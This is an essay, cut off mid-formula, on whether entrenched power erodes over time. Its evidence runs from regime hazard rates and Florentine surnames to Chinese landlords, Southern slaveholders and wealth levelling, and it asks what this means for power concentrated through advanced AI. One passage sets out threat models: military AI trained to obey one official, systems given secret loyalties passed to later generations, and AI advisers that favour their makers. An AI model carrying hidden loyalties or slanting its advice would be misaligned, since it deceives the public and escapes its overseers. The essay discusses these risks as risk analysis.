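# Do societies correct entrenched power, and would they correct power concentrated by AI?

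## What entrenched power is and how its removal is measured

Entrenched power is control over people, wealth or rules that its holders can use to keep that control. Examples include a ruling party that appoints the officials who count the votes, a landowning class that writes the inheritance law, and a company rich enough to buy any rival that starts to threaten it. Societies have still removed a good deal of such power over the centuries. Aristocracies have lost their estates, dictators have fled, and parties that had governed for decades have lost elections. Self-correction means that processes inside a society remove or spread entrenched power without a plan made in advance for that case.

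Historians and political scientists have long asked how far people can rely on societies to correct entrenched power, and the question now also applies to artificial intelligence. A few companies and governments control the most capable AI systems. If those systems come to do most of the work that people now do, whoever controls them could hold more power than any past ruler. It would then matter a great deal whether that power eroded as earlier rulers' power did.

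The sociologist Paul Starr treats entrenchment as a matter of degree. Starr (2019), in *Entrenchment*, describes much of today's politics as an effort to make changes that opponents will find hard to undo. In Public Books' *Democracy’s Long Game*, an interview about the book, he says entrenched things have "a high barrier to reversal" but are not eternal. In ordinary politics, the losers can try again later, as when one government raises a budget and the next cuts it. In the politics of entrenchment, they have good reason to think they may not recover for a very long time. American slavery was so entrenched that it took a war to end it. By 1860, Starr points out, investment in slaves exceeded all US investment in railroads and manufacturing.

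### The assumption that power corrects itself

Many people assume that if advanced AI put great power in few hands, elections, protest, competition, rivalry or time would undo it. They tend to raise this as an objection or an aside. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile Rose Hadshar wrote for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, contains one of the clearest versions, though Hadshar doubts the assumption and ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world. Among the arguments against her own case, she includes the possibility that power might stay distributed by default. The normal regulatory response, together with existing institutions in places like the United States, might be enough to share out the gains from automation and stop people misusing large AI workforces. Those who have power now, which in a democracy includes voters, civil society and the press, will also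 try very hard to keep it from newcomers, provided they can tell what is going on.

That argument mostly gives reasons why a small group would never get into a commanding position, and it leaves open what would happen if one did. Zershaaneh Qureshi, interviewing Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, makes the case that such a group would be removed. She says technologies and economic shifts have often let some group take too much control, but past totalitarian regimes such as the USSR and Nazi Germany have "all fallen eventually", not least because most people did not want them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that collected the judgements of 272 experts, includes a weaker version of this argument. According to one comment in the study, ten firms, mostly in AI, now make up a large share of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, but this "may just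 be a bubble and revert to the mean". If the trend ran for another five years, however, small adjustments would be unlikely to fix it, according to the same comment.

Another group of sceptics focuses on how fast AI will spread. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI can spread only as fast as people, firms and institutions change their habits. Electricity took nearly forty years from the first central generating station to produce a visible gain in productivity, because owners had to redesign their factories. If AI follows the same course, institutions will have decades to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor still want policy to prevent concentrated power, partly by making powerful AI widely available.

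Hadshar, however, argues that AI-enabled concentration of power would reinforce itself. The powerful already try to keep their power, and AI would give them better ways to do so. If machines did all the economic and military work, people who opposed the regime would have no labour to withhold and no force to exert, leaving them weaker than past disenfranchised groups.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing authority to AI systems does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, since people may keep real decision rights, the option of replacing the systems, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanence has to explain why those would fail. It seems equally fair to expect anyone who predicts correction to name the mechanism and what it depends on.

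### Four ways of losing power

"The regime fell" can describe very different events, and a good deal of optimism about self-correction comes from running them together.

The mildest form of removal replaces a ruler with someone from the same group. After Stalin died in 1953, other men took over, and the Communist Party continued to rule the Soviet Union until 1991. A bigger change puts a new group in the same position. In Iran in 1979, the shah's monarchy collapsed and a clerical leadership took over the state, but ordinary Iranians still could not remove their rulers. Power can also spread more widely, as it did in Spain, where voters chose a parliament in free elections within two years of Franco's death in 1975.

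An elite can also lose power formally but keep its advantage, which is easy to miss because the official record shows a successful reform. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) models how this happens. A change in political institutions, such as a wider franchise, shifts *de jure* power, which the law assigns. But it also gives the old elite a reason to invest in *de facto* power, which comes from money, organisation or force. That investment can offset some or all of the legal change. If it offsets enough, the result is what Acemoglu and Robinson call captured democracy, in which the democratic regime survives but chooses economic institutions that favour the elite.

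The meaning of a statistic depends on these distinctions. Political scientists use "regime" to mean the set of rules that determine which group leaders come from and who can constrain them, so a regime can outlast any one leader. A dataset of leaders records the Soviet succession of 1953 as an ending, while a dataset of regimes does not. Both record an ending in Iran in 1979, but only a measure of democracy distinguishes that change from Spain's transition to democracy. A captured democracy would look like a success in all three. The easiest outcome to count is therefore dislodging, in which the holders of power lose it, whether it passes to a new small group or spreads. The rate of dislodging is an upper limit on how often power becomes more widely shared.

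### Hazard rates and half-lives

To compare families, dictators and monopolies, researchers can borrow a tool from medical statistics and engineering. The hazard rate, written h, is the chance that a holder of power who has lasted until now loses it in the next year. Suppose h never changes. Then the same fraction of the survivors drops out in every short stretch of time, and the number remaining shrinks the way a radioactive sample does:

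S(t) = exp(−ht)

S(t) is the share of holders still in power after t years. The half-life is the time after which half of them have lost it. Setting S(t) to one half and taking logarithms gives

half-life = ln 2 / h, or about 0.693 / h

and the mean duration is simply 1 / h.

Imagine 1,000 dictatorships that all begin on the same day, each with a hazard rate of 5% a year. The mean duration is 1 / 0.05, or 20 years, and the half-life is 0.693 / 0.05, or about 14. After 20 years some 368 are still there; after 50 years, 82; after a century, 7. The mean is longer than the half-life because those few old regimes pull the average up. (The formula spreads the 5% evenly through the year. One draw a year at 5% gives a half-life of 13.5 years, a difference too small to matter for history.)

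A constant rate also implies that a dictatorship in its fiftieth year is as likely to fall within the next year as one in its first. In practice, the rate differs by type of regime and can decline as a regime ages, so the formula is a baseline to compare the historical record against.

Any constant hazard rate above zero eventually brings down every regime. Half of them fall within 14 years at a rate of 5% a year, and within 693 years at 0.1%. Lock-in, a state of affairs in which the chance of reversal has become so small that it may last indefinitely, means a hazard rate close to zero. The saying that all tyrants fall in the end is a bad argument against the possibility of lock-in, because it is equally true at 5% and at 0.1%. Hadshar is sceptical of claims that anything will last forever, but thinks extreme concentration would be bad enough if it lasted ten years or a hundred.

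### Counting the cases that have not ended

Most datasets end while some of the regimes in them are still in power. Statisticians call these cases censored, meaning that the regime is known only to have lasted at least until the data ended. Leaving these cases out because they have no end date can badly distort estimates of how long regimes last.

Counting only regimes that have fallen overstates how quickly regimes fall, because those still in power tend to be the most durable. Of ten hypothetical regimes, six fell after 5, 8, 10, 12, 15 and 20 years, a total of 70 years of rule. The other four are still in power after 30, 40, 50 and 60 years, which adds another 180. Counting only the six that fell gives six falls in 70 years, a hazard rate of 8.6% per year and a half-life of about 8 years. Counting all ten gives six falls in 250 years, a rate of 2.4% and a half-life of about 29 years. Treating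 the four survivors as if they fell on the last day of the data also overstates the rate, though by less, since it adds four falls that never happened and gives a rate of 4%.

Qureshi's examples, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, have this problem. They come to mind partly because they fell and their falls are widely written about. They lasted about 12 and 69 years, and we can learn little about regimes in general from an average of the two. A fair sample would also include the ruling parties of China and North Korea, which have been in power since the late 1940s. Nazi Germany is also a doubtful case of self-correction, since foreign armies destroyed it.

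Long survival can also be a misleading measure of entrenchment. Starr remarks that an institution may look entrenched only because no determined opponent has yet tried to undermine it. In a dataset that records only years in power, a group that went unchallenged for fifty years looks the same as one that defeated a challenge every decade over the same period, although only the second has shown that it is hard to remove.

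### What AI-enabled concentration would be

AI-enabled concentration means a small group gaining control over most important decisions because it controls advanced AI. 80,000 Hours names three routes to it. In a seizure of institutions, someone uses AI to take over a government or an army, for instance by training military systems to obey one official instead of the law, by hacking them, or by building in a secret loyalty that each generation of AI passes to the next. Economic dominance is slower. As machines replace workers, income moves to the machines' owners, and governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies and need their citizens less. In the extreme, one company or country outgrows the rest of the world combined. The third route is interference with what people can know, through secrecy, AI advisers that favour their makers, or targeted persuasion. Hadshar worries most about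 combinations, since wealth and control of institutions each help a group gain the other, and a confused public resists neither. She can picture an outcome that doesn't look like a coup, in which the United States still holds elections but a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. This would reverse the formal-loss problem, because the public would keep its legal power but lose actual control. The definition leaves out what *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* calls a power shift, where many actors still share power but none of them is human.

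### What corrections have needed

Past corrections of entrenched power have drawn on a few conditions that nobody designed for that purpose. The worry about AI is largely that it would weaken those conditions.

People who seized or entrenched power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply, as Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) observe in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. When enough of these people refused, the attempt failed. Advanced AI could remove this check by doing their work. But some coups have needed few participants. According to figures that Hadshar cites, sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such small forces win when everyone else stands aside, so a usurper may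 need active help from very few people to take power, although governing afterwards has taken many more.

Every human ruler dies, and the succession gives rivals a chance to take power. Hadshar suggests that a government run by AI systems could preserve a dead leader's values permanently. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions last for centuries partly because people can copy a text unchanged, and that a ruler could secure the permanent loyalty of AI supporters far more easily than that of human ones.

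Other powers conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union lost a long and visible competition with states that had different systems. A single world hegemon would face neither danger. Hadshar thinks that even if several powers remained, AI might let them enforce a permanent deal to divide the world and leave one another alone, though she is unsure whether the technology for this is possible.

**Information.** People have to see what is happening before they can resist it. Hadshar expects them to fight hard if they see that they are about to lose power for good. But she fears they won't be able to tell this apart from the usual corruption and collusion among business elites, especially when they are distracted by a possible war and mass unemployment.

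Elections come every few years, and courts and regulators are slower still. Hadshar accepts that human institutions would probably respond in time if change kept to its present speed, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor believe, but she does not find it plausible that change will stay that slow. She also thinks some routes to concentrated power don't depend on a sudden leap in AI. For example, over several years, a head of state could gradually buy military systems from competing companies and make them personally loyal.

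## How family wealth and status fade over generations

Over several generations, the descendants of rich families tend to drift back towards the average and other families take their places, without anyone planning it or fighting for it. This is the slowest way societies correct entrenched advantage, and it affects wealth and social standing more than power.

Economists measure how much of a family's income advantage persists with the intergenerational elasticity, which is the percentage difference in descendants' income that goes with a 1% difference in ancestors' income. If the elasticity between fathers and sons is 0.4 and one father earned 10% more than another, his son can expect to earn about 4% more than the other father's son. At an elasticity of 0, family background would make no difference to income, while at 1, the income gaps between families would pass on in full.

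### Why families fall back

The simplest reason family wealth fades is that heirs divide it. If parents split an estate equally among three children, and each generation does the same, every great-grandchild gets a twenty-seventh of it. To leave each child as rich as the parents were, the estate would have to triple within a generation. Over thirty years, that takes growth of about 3.7% a year after taxes and family spending.

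Marriage can offset the division of fortunes among heirs. If heirs marry people as rich as themselves and each couple has two children, each child inherits as much as one parent had. Division therefore shrinks a fortune mainly when rich couples have more than two children or when heirs marry people with less money. Leaving everything to the eldest son also keeps an estate whole, but his brothers and sisters inherit nothing.

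Then there is the question of what the heirs are like. The economists Gary Becker and Nigel Tomes built the model that most later research starts from in *Human Capital and the Rise and Fall of Families* (1986). Children inherit only part of whatever made their parents successful, whether it came through genes or upbringing, and luck does the rest. In its simplest form the model is

I(t+1) = a + b × I(t) + e

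where I(t) is the parents' income, I(t+1) is the child's, a is a constant, e is luck, and b is the share of the parents' distance from the average that passes to the child. (If the incomes are in logarithms, b is the elasticity.) When b is below 1, the children of very rich parents are usually rich, but less so than their parents. A family can also lose its rank without losing any money. A fortune in land looks smaller once the neighbours have made larger ones in railways.

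Rich parents can counteract this by leaving more to a child they expect to earn less than they did. Becker and Tomes found that if parents could borrow and save freely on their children's behalf, differences in what families consume would not close at all. They called this implication "disquieting" but argued that it doesn't hold in practice, mainly because richer parents have more children, children don't marry perfect equals, and parents cannot pass on debts. They also took it as obvious that people's resources have essentially nothing to do with those of their distant ancestors, but nobody had yet checked this over centuries.

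Becker and Tomes's best-known claim, as worded in their abstract, is that ancestors' advantages in earnings are almost all "wiped out in three generations". In the full text, which they reprinted in a later book (Becker and Tomes 1994), they add the condition that the link between fathers' and sons' lifetime earnings is no stronger than 0.4. At 0.4, a family with twice the average income would have children with incomes 40% above the average, grandchildren 16% above and great-grandchildren 6% above. At 0.2, as Guner (2015) points out, even the grandchildren would be only 4% above.

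Early studies suggested that earnings advantages fade quickly. In most of the studies that Becker and Tomes collected in 1986, a 10% rise in a father's earnings went with a rise of less than 2% in his son's. The highest figure, from the English city of York, was 4.4%. But most of those studies used only a few years of each man's earnings, and a father's unusually good or bad year makes the link look weaker than it is. More recent estimates for Italy, the United States, Britain and France are mostly between 4% and 5%. Becker and Tomes also expected disadvantages to fade more slowly for families who face lasting discrimination, such as black Americans.

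### Florence in 1427 and 2011

In 1427 the republic of Florence, short of money after long wars with Milan, ordered a new tax survey. Officials recorded the occupation, property and investments of about 10,000 households with some 1,900 surnames. *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* (Barone and Mocetti, 2021) compared these households with people of the same surnames who paid tax in Florence in 2011. An earlier draft (Barone and Mocetti, 2016) opened with the three-generations sentence and a similar one from the Arab historian Ibn Khaldun, who wrote in 1377 that a family's prestige lasts four generations.

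They first estimated what people with each surname typically earned and owned in 1427, then tested whether this predicted the average earnings and wealth of people with that surname in 2011. The match covered about 800 surnames and 52,000 taxpayers, roughly a quarter of the Italian taxpayers in the city. The 1427 earnings are rough estimates based on each household head's occupation, and the 2011 wealth figures are rough estimates based on the property income on tax returns.

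The elasticity of earnings in 2011 with respect to ancestors' earnings in 1427 was between 0.039 and 0.045. Someone descended from a family at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earned about 5% more in 2011 than someone descended from a family at the 10th. The same comparison for wealth gives a gap of 12%. The wealth gap is larger even though the wealth elasticity is lower, between about 0.02 and 0.03, because wealth was much more unequal than earnings in 1427.

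These averages include a great deal of movement up and down. Ancestors' earnings alone account for less than 1% of the differences in earnings between surnames in 2011. Among descendants of the top third of earners, 40% were still in the top third, compared with the 33% expected by chance, and 25% were in the bottom third. Descendants of the bottom third were spread almost evenly across all three thirds. So having high-earning ancestors seems to have protected families from falling more than having low-earning ancestors kept them from rising. Low wealth also persisted, however, with 41.5% of the poorest third's descendants still in the poorest third. Four of the five surnames with the highest earnings in 2011 had belonged mostly to guild members or lawyers in 1427, but the surname with the second-lowest earnings had belonged mostly to doctors.

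Barone and Mocetti also looked at elite occupations, using registers for the whole province. People were more likely to be lawyers, bankers or goldsmiths if more people with their surname had done the same work in 1427. These links were tiny, and the link for doctors and pharmacists was too weak to distinguish from zero.

Sharing a surname does not prove descent, but Italy suits this method unusually well because it has a huge number of surnames and many are local. The surnames in the study are nearly six times as common in Florence as in Italy as a whole. When Barone and Mocetti gave more weight to rare surnames, which are more likely to indicate a real family link, the earnings elasticity rose to 0.069, as expected if false matches were diluting a real link. They also reassigned the surnames at random a million times, and fewer than 1% of those shuffles gave an elasticity as high as the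 real one.

The missing families are a bigger worry. More than half of the surnames from 1427 have no match in the 2011 data, and if families that lost wealth or status were more likely to leave or die out, the study would overstate how long advantage lasted. Barone and Mocetti tested the worst plausible case, in which the missing families' descendants had incomes unrelated to their ancestors'. The elasticity fell to 0.016, which is only marginally distinguishable from zero. *Indirect Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility* (Del Pizzo, Nybom and Stuhler, 2026) still cites the Florence study as an example of work that may be flawed because it leaves out migrants.

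### What 0.04 implies for each generation

If every generation keeps the same share, b, of its parents' advantage, then bⁿ of the original advantage remains after n generations. About twenty generations of thirty years separate 1427 and 2011, so an elasticity of 0.04 implies that b is the twentieth root of 0.04, or about 0.85.

| Share kept by each generation | Left after 3 generations | Left after 20 generations | Time for the advantage to halve |
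|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6% | about a hundred-millionth | 23 years |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | about a millionth | 30 years |
| 0.85 | 61% | 4% | 128 years |

The gap between the first row and the last is very large, even allowing for uncertainty in the Florence estimate. The worst-case figure of 0.016 still implies that each generation kept 0.81 of the previous generation's advantage, and the 0.069 from rare surnames implies 0.87. If these estimates are even roughly right, Becker and Tomes greatly overestimated how fast family advantage fades.

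But the calculation assumes that the parent–child elasticity was the same for all families over six centuries, and that only parents influence how their children fare. The elasticity in Italy today is about 0.5. Barone and Mocetti calculate that if it fell to that level during the twentieth century, it must have been about 0.91 before. They think a fall is plausible because surnames predicted income much better in 1427 than in 2005, and industry, compulsory schooling and the welfare state all arrived in between. Alternatively, grandparents may have their own influence. If it is a third as strong as that of parents, a parent–child elasticity of about 0.6 is enough to produce the long-run result.

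The remaining advantage, 0.04, is small. If one person earned twice as much as a neighbour in 1427, that person's descendants earn about 3% more than the neighbour's. Drift eventually removed nearly all of the earlier advantage, but it took centuries.

### Do surnames exaggerate persistence?

The economic historian Gregory Clark had already argued that family status fades slowly in *The Son Also Rises* (2014), which uses surnames from several countries. He and his co-authors often find that 0.7 to 0.8 of a family's status passes to the next generation, and Clark proposed as a law of social mobility that the rate is similar across societies and periods. In his view, ordinary studies miss this persistence because one person's income is a noisy sign of a family's underlying status. For example, a capable daughter of a rich family may choose badly paid work, and her children may then do very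 well. Averaging over everyone with the same surname cancels out much of this noise.

Clark's critics reply that surname averages reflect more than family inheritance. American surnames correlate with race and Italian surnames with region, so surname studies may partly measure how slowly the gaps between races or regions close. Clark also concentrated on unusually elite or poor surnames. Both objections apply less to the Florence study because it covers a single city and surnames of every rank.

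Del Pizzo and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two sides. People inherit many traits that affect income, and some last much longer than others. If children get only a fifth of their parents' grit, the family resemblance is almost gone after three generations. If four-fifths of another trait, such as where the family lives, passes on, traces remain after twenty. People who share a surname are often distant cousins, and distant cousins resemble each other mostly in the long-lasting traits, so surname averages give those traits extra weight. US census data for men and their fathers fit this account. Surname estimates were higher than father–son estimates and rose with the number of people sharing a name, while the father–son estimates barely changed.

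On this view, Clark's numbers are too high as a measure of how much children resemble their parents, but they may be a good guide to persistence over many generations. Del Pizzo and colleagues give an example of how much the two can differ. Half of the variation in income comes from something that parents pass on perfectly, and the other half comes from luck that they don't pass on at all. The correlation between parents and children is 0.5, which looks like fairly high mobility, but the correlation is also 0.5 with grandparents and with ancestors twenty generations back.

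Belloc, Drago and colleagues (2023), in *Multigenerational Transmission of Wealth*, found a similar pattern in Florence without relying only on surnames. Fifteenth-century tax records often name a man's father and grandfather, so the researchers could follow households through the registers of 1427, 1457 and 1480. The correlation between the wealth ranks of fathers and sons was about 0.48, not far above the 0.3 to 0.4 found in modern Sweden. This is some evidence against the idea that medieval Florence was almost immobile. The 2016 draft of the earlier surname study of Florence estimated an income elasticity of 0.8 to 0.9 for that period, though income and wealth rank are different measures.

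If only parents mattered, the correlation between grandfathers and grandsons should have been roughly 0.24, the square of the parent–child correlation of about 0.48, but it was 0.44. Belloc and colleagues explain this with a hidden endowment, perhaps ability or connections, of which each generation kept about 0.9. Luck unrelated to this endowment accounted for some 45% of the differences in wealth at any one time. Their model projects that a trace of advantage would remain after nineteen generations, though a fainter one than Barone and Mocetti found. The 0.9 estimate rests on only 223 grandfather–grandson pairs, and its margin of error extends down to about 0.4. But it agrees with the surname studies and, because it uses individual family links, avoids the usual objection to surname averages.

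### Wealth and command

These records measure earnings, property and occupation, but not who could give orders to whom. A family can keep all three while losing any say in government, or hold a powerful position that doesn't appear on a tax return.

The Florentine republic filled its main offices by a mixture of election and lottery from lists of eligible citizens, and the Medici family captured that system during the fifteenth century. Belloc and colleagues find fairly free movement up and down the wealth ranking in the same period, so a historian with only the tax registers could see a mobile society and miss that one family was taking over its government. Wealth and political office were still related, since households whose father and grandfather had both held office kept their wealth rank more reliably than others did.

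The drift also changes which families are at the top without necessarily lowering the top. In Becker and Tomes's equation, inequality does not shrink to zero when b is below 1. It settles where new luck adds as much difference between families as the drift removes, with a variance of

V = σ² / (1 − b²)

where σ² is the variance of luck. Families keep changing places while the distance between rich and poor stays the same. In the Florentine state that distance even grew between the late fourteenth and late eighteenth centuries, according to research by Guido Alfani and Francesco Ammannati that Barone and Mocetti cite. This is dislodging in a very gradual form, and it need not spread wealth any more widely.

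### What the drift needs

Families change rank when one generation hands over to the next. A talented banker may have a less talented son, but this doesn't affect the bank until the banker dies or retires. Companies and foundations have no natural lifespan, and they can hire talented managers instead of relying on heirs. An owner who never had to hand over control would escape most of the process that Becker and Tomes described.

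For inheritance to erode a family's wealth, estates also have to divide faster than they grow. A single heir inherits the whole estate, but with three heirs, the estate must grow by the 3.7% a year calculated above for each share to match the original. If advanced AI raised the return on capital well beyond that rate, even large families could leave each heir richer than the previous generation, provided they didn't spend the extra return.

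Newcomers also need a way to gain wealth and status. In fifteenth-century Florence, one way was marriage. Belloc and colleagues found that between 1427 and 1457, wealth mobility was higher among families that had recently joined the network of intermarried households than among the rest. In later centuries, new industries and schools let people without property earn a good living from skills that the old families did not control. But family networks can also help old families keep their position. After the American Civil War destroyed the fortunes of the South's richest slaveholders, their children recovered almost completely within a generation, helped by family connections.

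## War, revolution and taxation as levellers of wealth

Inheritance and luck take centuries to wear down a fortune, but a war or a revolution can do it in a few years. Armies destroy buildings and ships, new governments seize land, and a change in the law can abolish a whole kind of property, as emancipation ended legal ownership of slaves. When a plague kills much of the workforce, the survivors can demand higher wages, and landowners earn less from their land. But families that lose their property in these ways still have their skills and connections, which can be enough to rebuild their wealth.

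### Catastrophe or wider ownership

The historian Walter Scheidel argued in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large falls in inequality have come from mass war, revolution, state collapse and plague. If he is right, societies have rarely reduced a great concentration of wealth peacefully.

In *Wealth and History*, the economist Daniel Waldenström (2024) doubts that lasting equalisation needs either wars or progressive taxes. He attributes the equalisation of the twentieth century to higher wages, better schooling, democracy and new financial institutions, which let millions of workers save for the first time, mostly by buying homes and paying into pensions. According to the Independent Institute's review of his book, housing and funded pensions made up about a quarter of all wealth in 1890, and farms and businesses made up most of the rest. By 2010 the proportions had almost reversed. The wealth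 of the poorest nine-tenths grew 24-fold in France, 26-fold in the United States, 54-fold in Sweden and 80-fold in Britain. On this view, the share of wealth held by the rich fell mainly because everyone else grew wealthier.

In *The top rich in Europe in the long run of history* (2017), the economic historian Guido Alfani estimates the share of wealth that belonged to the richest tenth of Europeans. His estimates go back far enough to test both accounts.

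| Year | Share of the richest tenth |
|---|---|
| 1340 | about 65% |
| After the Black Death of 1347–51 | about 45–50% |
| 1910 | almost 90% |
| 1950 | 75% |
| 2010 | about 65% |

After the Black Death, the rich took until the second half of the seventeenth century to regain their earlier share of wealth. Wages had risen, so more people could buy property, and large estates had broken up because so many owners died at once and their heirs divided the land.

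Alfani's *Inequality in history* finds only two exceptions to the growth of inequality over seven centuries, the first in the century or so after the Black Death and the second from 1914 to the mid-1970s. Both began with a catastrophe, as Scheidel would expect. But later plagues did not have the same effect, which the American Economic Association's summary of Alfani's work attributes to how people had adapted their institutions in the meantime. So even mass death may not level wealth if the rich have had time to prepare for it.

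The timing of the twentieth-century fall favours Waldenström more. The richest tenth's share of wealth fell by about 15 percentage points between 1910 and 1950, a period that includes both world wars, and kept falling through the next quarter-century of peace. In the Human Progress interview *The Rise of Wealth Equality in the West*, Waldenström says the share halved over the century, which would put it at about 45%. Alfani's figure is higher, at about 65%, after a rise that began in the 1980s. About two-thirds of the fall came after 1950 on Waldenström's figure, and at least two-fifths on Alfani's. Sweden also became more equal, though it stayed out of both wars.

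The wars probably started the levelling, and wages and home ownership then drove much of it. The effects of war are hard to separate completely from those of wages and home ownership, because Britain and France regulated capital unusually tightly in mid-century, partly because of the wars. But if Waldenström is even partly right, a good deal of the levelling depended on ordinary people earning enough to save.

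### China's landlord families

The Chinese Communists went further than almost anyone in trying to remove an elite's advantages permanently. During the land reform of 1947 to 1953, local committees labelled every rural household as landlord, rich peasant, middle peasant, poor peasant or hired labourer. They took land from the landlords and rich peasants, about 6% of the rural population, and gave it to the others. During the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976, the government closed most senior high schools and universities for years, and those that reopened chose students largely by class label.

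*Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) followed these families over three generations. The researchers used the archives of 639 counties to calculate the Gini coefficient for land, which is 0 when every household owns the same amount and 1 when one household owns all of it. The average coefficient fell from 0.5 to 0.1. In about two-thirds of the counties, poor peasants ended up with slightly more land per person than the former landlords.

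Class labels passed from father to child until the 1980s, so most people still knew theirs when asked in a national survey in 2010. Researchers could therefore compare about 26,400 rural adults with others of the same age in the same county. In the generation that grew up during the revolutions, people from landlord and rich-peasant families earned 18% less than others and had no more schooling. Their children, born between 1966 and 1990, earned 16% more than others and had nine more months of schooling. That income advantage was 71% as large as that of families with a Communist Party member.

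Alesina and colleagues think it unlikely that former landlord families had hidden wealth, because they were more likely than others to go hungry in the famine of 1959 to 1961, and the state soon abolished private landownership. These families also migrated no more than others and received no more money from relatives elsewhere.

Parents' teaching at home seems to have mattered more. Even the generation that the schools had shut out did better than its neighbours on reading tests. The grandchildren were more likely than others to say that hard work decides success, and they worked about 235 more hours a year. The difference in attitudes was largest among people who lived with their parents and almost disappeared among those whose parents had died early, as one would expect if parents passed the attitudes on in daily life. Accounting for values and attitudes reduced the income gap by 75%, though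 this is only a correlation.

Family networks probably helped as well. Descendants of the old elite still tended to marry each other. Their income advantage was larger in counties where a few surnames dominated, a sign of strong clans. A one-standard-deviation rise in surname concentration went with a 31% larger advantage. Communist Party families got no such benefit.

This recovery is striking, but it was only partial. Landlords had owned about six times as much land as poor peasants, while their grandchildren earned 16% more than their neighbours. Most of the landlords had also been closer to prosperous farmers than to great magnates, with around six acres per person. Their families regained higher incomes but not political power. The revolution permanently replaced the landlords with the Party as the power in the villages, and few members of their families belonged to it. The income gains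 came only after 1978, when the government allowed private business again and restored competitive university entrance.

### Slaveholding families after the American Civil War

In 1860, enslaved people accounted for about half of the wealth of the American South. Emancipation wiped that wealth out, almost entirely without compensation. Between 1860 and 1870, the wealth of a typical white Southern household fell by 38%, and that of a household at the 90th percentile fell by 75%.

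Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019), in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, compared white families who were equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in slaves, to separate the effect of losing slaves from that of the South's general ruin. Many slaveholders were hard to find by name in the census, so the researchers mainly compared families whose surnames were common among large slaveholders in a county with families whose surnames were not. They also checked the results on a smaller group they could match directly.

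By 1870, former slaveholders had about 38% less wealth than families who had been equally rich but owned no slaves. Their sons had almost entirely caught up by 1900, and their grandsons had fully caught up by 1940, according to the version that Ager and colleagues published in 2021.

They tested several explanations for this:

- Inherited ability: the pattern barely changed when they allowed for all fixed differences between surnames.
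- Business sense: sons also recovered in the cities, where the comparison families included merchants and manufacturers, who presumably had plenty of it.
- Experience of managing plantation workers: the sons of small slaveholders recovered too, and so did sons in counties that grew little cotton.

The remaining explanation is marriage and family connections. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry into other slaveholding families, particularly families that had lost less in the war. Ager and colleagues also cite a history of North Carolina in which more than 60% of textile mill owners came from prominent planter or farming families.

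The evidence for marriage is fairly indirect. The researchers guessed who a wife's father was from her first name, age and state of birth. The 1900 census did not ask about wealth, so they estimated it from each man's occupation and where he lived. A struggling farmer and a rich one in the same county would get the same estimate, which could hide some of the remaining gap.

The recovery was also only relative to other white Southerners. Compared with Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860, the sons in 1900 still carried about a quarter of their fathers' losses, and the grandsons in 1940 still carried about a tenth.

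Unlike Chinese landlords, most former slaveholders kept their land. Proposals to divide the big estates among freed people had failed by 1866. Planters then lobbied for laws that made it harder for black workers to leave, an example of the investment in *de facto* power that Acemoglu and Robinson describe. Even so, nobody in the South could legally own another person again. In both countries, the upheaval was better at abolishing a form of power than at preventing elite families from regaining their position.

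### If machines replace workers

Families in China and the South rebuilt their position largely through work and business, and Waldenström's homebuyers saved from their wages. Advanced AI could weaken all of these routes. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued this in a December 2025 essay that started a long debate among economists.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel start from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate without limit unless wars, heavy taxes or spendthrift heirs interrupt it. They think he was wrong about the past, because machines have needed people to run them. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. As the rich accumulated more capital, each extra unit earned less and workers became more valuable, so the concentration of wealth corrected itself.

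The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. In the standard model with a constant σ,

capital income / wage income = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where K is capital, L is labour and c is a constant. Suppose that capital's owners get 30% of all income and workers get 70%, and the amount of capital per worker then doubles. If σ is 0.5, the owners' share falls to about 18%. If σ is 2, it rises to about 38%, and every further doubling raises it again. A review of 2,419 estimates, which Trammell and Patel cite, found that σ has been low, at least in the United States. They expect AI and robots to push it above 1, because machines that can do everything a worker does stay useful however many there are.

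Ownership of the machines would then matter a great deal. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the shares that households hold in public companies, and the poorer half own 1%. Much of the poorer half's wealth is housing, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. So housing, one of the two assets that spread wealth in the twentieth century, would do little for its owners in this economy. Pensions would do better because pension funds hold shares, but most people pay into them out of wages.

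Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could reach about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. In practice, the rich save more and get into better investments, so the gap would keep growing. New founders now displace some old fortunes, but that would stop once AI systems founded the companies and investors owned the AI systems. A family could then lose its place mainly by spending its money, and an heir who did so could probably never earn it back.

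In that case, a family that lost its capital to expropriation could not recover through education or hard work, as the Chinese and Southern families did, so the levelling might last longer. But someone born without capital would have no way to become wealthy either.

### What might keep labour valuable

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise but doubts that it will approach 100%. For that to happen without labour becoming worthless, capital has to keep growing faster than labour forever. Investors will only keep adding machines while

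A > δ + ρ

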